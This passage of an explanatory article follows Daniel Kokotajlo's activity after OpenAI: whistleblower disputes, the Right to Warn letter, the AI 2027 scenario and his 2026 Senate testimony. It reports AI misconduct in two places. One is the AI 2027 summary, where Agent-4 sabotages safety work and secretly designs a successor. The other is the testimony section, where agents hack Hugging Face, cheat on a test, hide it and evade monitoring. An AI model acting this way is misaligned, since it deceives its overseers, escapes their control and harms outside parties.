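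The researchers give a different account in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, in July. He says that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him the problem was the way he did it. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The letter says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from what he shared. All three deny leaking to the press.

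Their account is more detailed than OpenAI's, which makes it easier to disprove, but outsiders have only one side's version of most of the facts. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers.

Neither side mentions OpenAI demanding that the three give up the right to criticise it. They published their letter about a week after they were fired, which the 2024 exit papers would have forbidden if they had signed them. But refusing those papers would not have protected them, because OpenAI fired them over what they did with information while still employed. They say the firings have left former colleagues afraid to speak, so dismissals may now have some of the effect that Linch attributed to the clause.

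As a remedy, Kokotajlo had suggested to Patel in 2025 that the law should permit employees to tell the government about a dangerous secret project, even if it didn't protect them from retaliation. His reason was that some people, himself included, care a great deal about whether something is legal. Such a law would have done little for Korbak, since METR is a private non-profit and not part of the government.

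## What did he do with his freedom to speak?

Kokotajlo first campaigned for other insiders to have the same freedom, then went back to forecasting, this time in public. In April 2025 he published *AI 2027*, and in September 2026 he criticised OpenAI before a Senate subcommittee. The refusal brought him attention and at least one important collaborator, but it changed what he could legally say less than one might expect.

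### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Nanda was the only current employee of an AI company to sign by name, as the four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all prominent AI scientists, endorsed the letter.

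The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let current and former employees raise concerns in public, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
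4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The first principle would have ruled out both threats OpenAI made to departing staff: cancelling their units and shutting them out of sales. Kokotajlo had already avoided the non-disparagement clause by refusing to sign. The last two principles dealt with confidentiality, which he was still obliged to keep. The signatories wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns.

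The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide when the other processes had failed, and nobody can take back a secret once it is published. The signatories partly answered this objection by agreeing that people should first use an adequate anonymous channel, once one existed.

They considered ordinary whistleblower law too narrow because it focuses on illegal activity, and governments did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. For example, an employee who thinks a legal product launch is reckless has no violation to report.

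OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement clause for most departing employees before the letter appeared, and legislators have since taken up some of the letter's other demands. California's SB 53 protects people who disclose safety risks, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that the risk must be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The proposed federal law would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone has broken the law. An employee who warned that AI agents might break into another company's servers would have a much better chance of protection under the federal standard.

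The federal proposal has moved slowly. According to the U.S. Congress record of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), senators introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. In August Sayidali and colleagues still described the amendment as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

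### How AI 2027 came about

In August 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo published a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". He told Patel that he had meant to continue it through AGI and superintelligence, but that he "basically chickened out" and deleted the last chapter when he got to 2027, because so much was uncertain by then.

After leaving OpenAI, he founded the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, to write the sequel, *AI 2027*. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranked first on a forecasting leaderboard run by the research organisation RAND; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and Scott Alexander, who rewrote their material as a story. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people.

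### From automated coding to superintelligence

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for the leading American developers. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, and the authors measure its success with a progress multiplier. OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, which means that one week of work with AI improves algorithms as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier excludes gains from buying more computing power, which the authors estimate account for about half of current AI progress.

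In March 2027 OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder, which does the programming involved in AI research as well as the best human but faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because programming is just one part of research. Experiments still take computing power, and someone still has to judge which ones are worth running.

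The next milestone, in August, is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all the intellectual work of AI research, not just the coding. By September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of one such system, Agent-4, and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. An AI vastly better than any human at AI research follows in November, and superintelligence in December.

OpenBrain has trained Agent-4 mainly to succeed at difficult tasks, and can check its honesty only in a narrow range of them. Agent-4's goals end up different from the ones the company wrote down. Agent-3, the previous model, finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety work when random noise is added to it, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. The human researchers learn of this afterwards.

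### The leak and the two endings

OpenBrain's safety researchers circulate a memo about Agent-4 and ask the company to stop using the model. Executives hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain.

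The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge when the committee decides whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, its members vote 6–4 to continue, Agent-4 secretly designs a successor to serve its own interests, and people lose control. In the slowdown ending, the committee chooses caution and humans stay in charge. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, and they say the slowdown ending isn't a recommendation.

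The leak therefore takes the decision away from the company but doesn't guarantee a good one. It also resembles the case the letter's fourth principle was meant to cover, where someone publishes confidential evidence after internal warnings have failed. Refusing to sign had not given Kokotajlo the right to do this. Earlier in the story, OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might blow the whistle.

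### Did the refusal make AI 2027 possible?

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign made little legal difference to the AI 2027 scenario. OpenAI released most former employees from the non-disparagement clause in May 2024, nearly a year before the scenario came out, so a colleague who had signed the usual agreement could have helped write it. Kokotajlo had more freedom than such a colleague for only a few weeks. He used that time well by telling Vox that he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. His refusal also helped bring about the release, so it may have done more for his former colleagues' legal freedom than for his own.

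The refusal did more to win him attention and help. Alexander told Patel that it was one reason he couldn't say no when the team asked him to help with the writing. Another was that he admired the 2021 forecast and had written about Kokotajlo's opinions before he knew of the refusal. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he wrote that he had been volunteering part-time since October. Alexander might still have joined without the refusal, though perhaps less readily.

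Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who had risked millions in equity to speak out about AI safety. But Roose's New York Times report on the scenario, available in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), left out the equity and described him as a former OpenAI researcher who left because he thought the company was acting recklessly. The short biography on the scenario's website also omits the refusal and mentions that his earlier predictions have held up well.

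Kokotajlo risked a fortune by refusing to sign, which is good evidence that he meant what he said, but people also make sacrifices for false beliefs. Alexander took the refusal as a sign of competence as well as honesty, but it is only evidence of honesty. Kokotajlo's 2021 post is better evidence of his skill as a forecaster. In it he anticipated sweeping controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason in writing before they answer. Alexander called the post almost exactly right, but Kokotajlo thought that was an overstatement and said he had got "a bunch of stuff right, a bunch of stuff wrong".

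The refusal also showed that Kokotajlo was willing to give up his financial stake in OpenAI, but he probably kept it, and if so, he would gain from OpenAI's success. His team also has some financial connection to the industry. Astral Codex Ten lists Jonas Vollmer, a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in Anthropic, as a member of the team.

### How well founded was the forecast?

Ali Farhadi, who led the Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory in Seattle, told Roose that the forecast didn't seem to be "grounded in scientific evidence". Roose himself doubted that AI systems that were superhuman at coding would automatically pick up the other skills they needed for general intelligence, and he distrusted predictions of progress without major bottlenecks.

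Farhadi's criticism is too sweeping. AI 2027 starts from measurements by METR, which found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. It calculates that if the trend kept speeding up, AI could by March 2027 complete tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. It also allows for bottlenecks, so in its scenario 200,000 superhuman coders speed up OpenBrain's research only fourfold.

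Roose's doubt about the other skills is harder to answer. Alexander told Patel that coding matters because it accelerates AI research, and that enough acceleration could "mop up" whatever AI still does badly. In the story, OpenBrain uses its automated coders to build training exercises for those weaker skills. This explains how the gap might close, but not why it should close within months. AI 2027 notes that good judgement about which experiments to run is difficult to train, because results come back slowly and there is little data to learn from. It also acknowledges that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it describes.

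The title caused a separate misunderstanding. In November 2025 the authors added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, while their medians were somewhat later. Someone can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still expect AGI to take longer. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He defended the detail by saying that although a vague story is more likely to be true, a specific one gives people a hypothesis to examine.

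The authors caused some of the confusion themselves. Kokotajlo had told Roose that they predicted AI would be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so", without mentioning a later median. In July 2025 they moved their median for the superhuman coder a year and a half later, and in December they replaced a graph whose curve they had generated incorrectly. They posted these corrections on the scenario's page.

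### The Senate testimony of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate homeland security subcommittee about attacks by AI agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that Altman had declined an invitation to appear. Much of the hearing concerned the break-in at Hugging Face. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

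Kokotajlo told the senators that there had been several such swarms, and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure. The company had let METR investigate only one incident and had given it six days on its premises. He compared this to inviting someone to Jurassic Park to investigate a worker's death and forbidding questions about the other dinosaur escapes.

He also drew a lesson about safety testing. The agents had apparently received some training to behave as intended and had scored reasonably well when tested on this, but they attacked Hugging Face anyway. He expected such failures to become harder to notice because AI systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested, their written reasoning is getting harder to monitor, and they are becoming good enough at hacking to hide what they have done. Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation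 Apollo Research, supported the point about written reasoning, saying that researchers had found reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before that people could not fully understand.

The break-in is better evidence about oversight than about everyday use. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, but nobody had told them to attack an outside company or hide their cheating.

Kokotajlo proposed that AI companies be far more transparent about what happens inside them and shift computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each devote about half of their computing power to AI research and development, and suggested reducing that to a figure such as 10%. This would free 40% of each company's computing power for safety research or for serving customers, which he said would also lower prices. He thought the US government should intervene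 because company leaders had agreed on the need to slow down but had done little about it.

The second proposal could hardly work without the first, because a company under a 10% cap would have good reason to relabel research as safety work or product development, and an outsider would need detailed access to catch it. Kokotajlo suggested judging success by whether progress towards automated research slowed down. That is harder to fake than an accounting category, but measuring it also requires data from the companies.

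Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst feared instead that China would not slow down if the United States did, Liu reported. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let AI agents operate freely in its economy. He has a point about agents that escape control, but China could control its agents tightly and still race to build better ones.

In his testimony, Kokotajlo relied on METR's investigation and a published statement by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, rather than on secrets from his own time at the company. A non-disparagement clause would forbid this kind of criticism.

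### His forecasts since leaving

Kokotajlo's forecasts are easy to misquote because they are about different events. An AI system could automate AI research before it matched people at all other work, and superintelligence would be a further step.

| Date | What he forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | AGI | 50% chance by 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely single year, median somewhat later |
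| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty |
| September 2026 | AI automates the whole process of AI research | About 50% by the end of 2028 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| 27 November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | More than 50% before 2029 |

The change in November 2026 followed new estimates from METR. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and its guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario, but the size of that lead is very uncertain because METR's range ran from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The update counted AI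 researchers as superhuman once a company would rather have only them than the best human researchers working without AI.

Later that month he discussed the subject with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20%. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. They disagreed mainly about what happens once AI can do AI research. Kokotajlo thought progress would probably accelerate a great deal. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to be confident that better AI could keep finding much more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of computing power and data, and so make ten years of progress in perhaps six months.

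Patel wrote in his introduction that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo was more careful in the opening exchange, saying that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027 and might come in 2028 or 2029. When Patel suggested that he thought everyone would probably be dead within a couple of years, Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people would probably lose control to misaligned AI in that time unless the companies slowed down substantially.

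The two men agreed that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge, and that even Erdil's 20% was high enough to require a serious plan. If companies at the end of 2027 would still rather have the best human researchers than an all-AI staff, that will be early but weak evidence against Kokotajlo's latest forecast, since he thought automation that year only slightly more likely than not.
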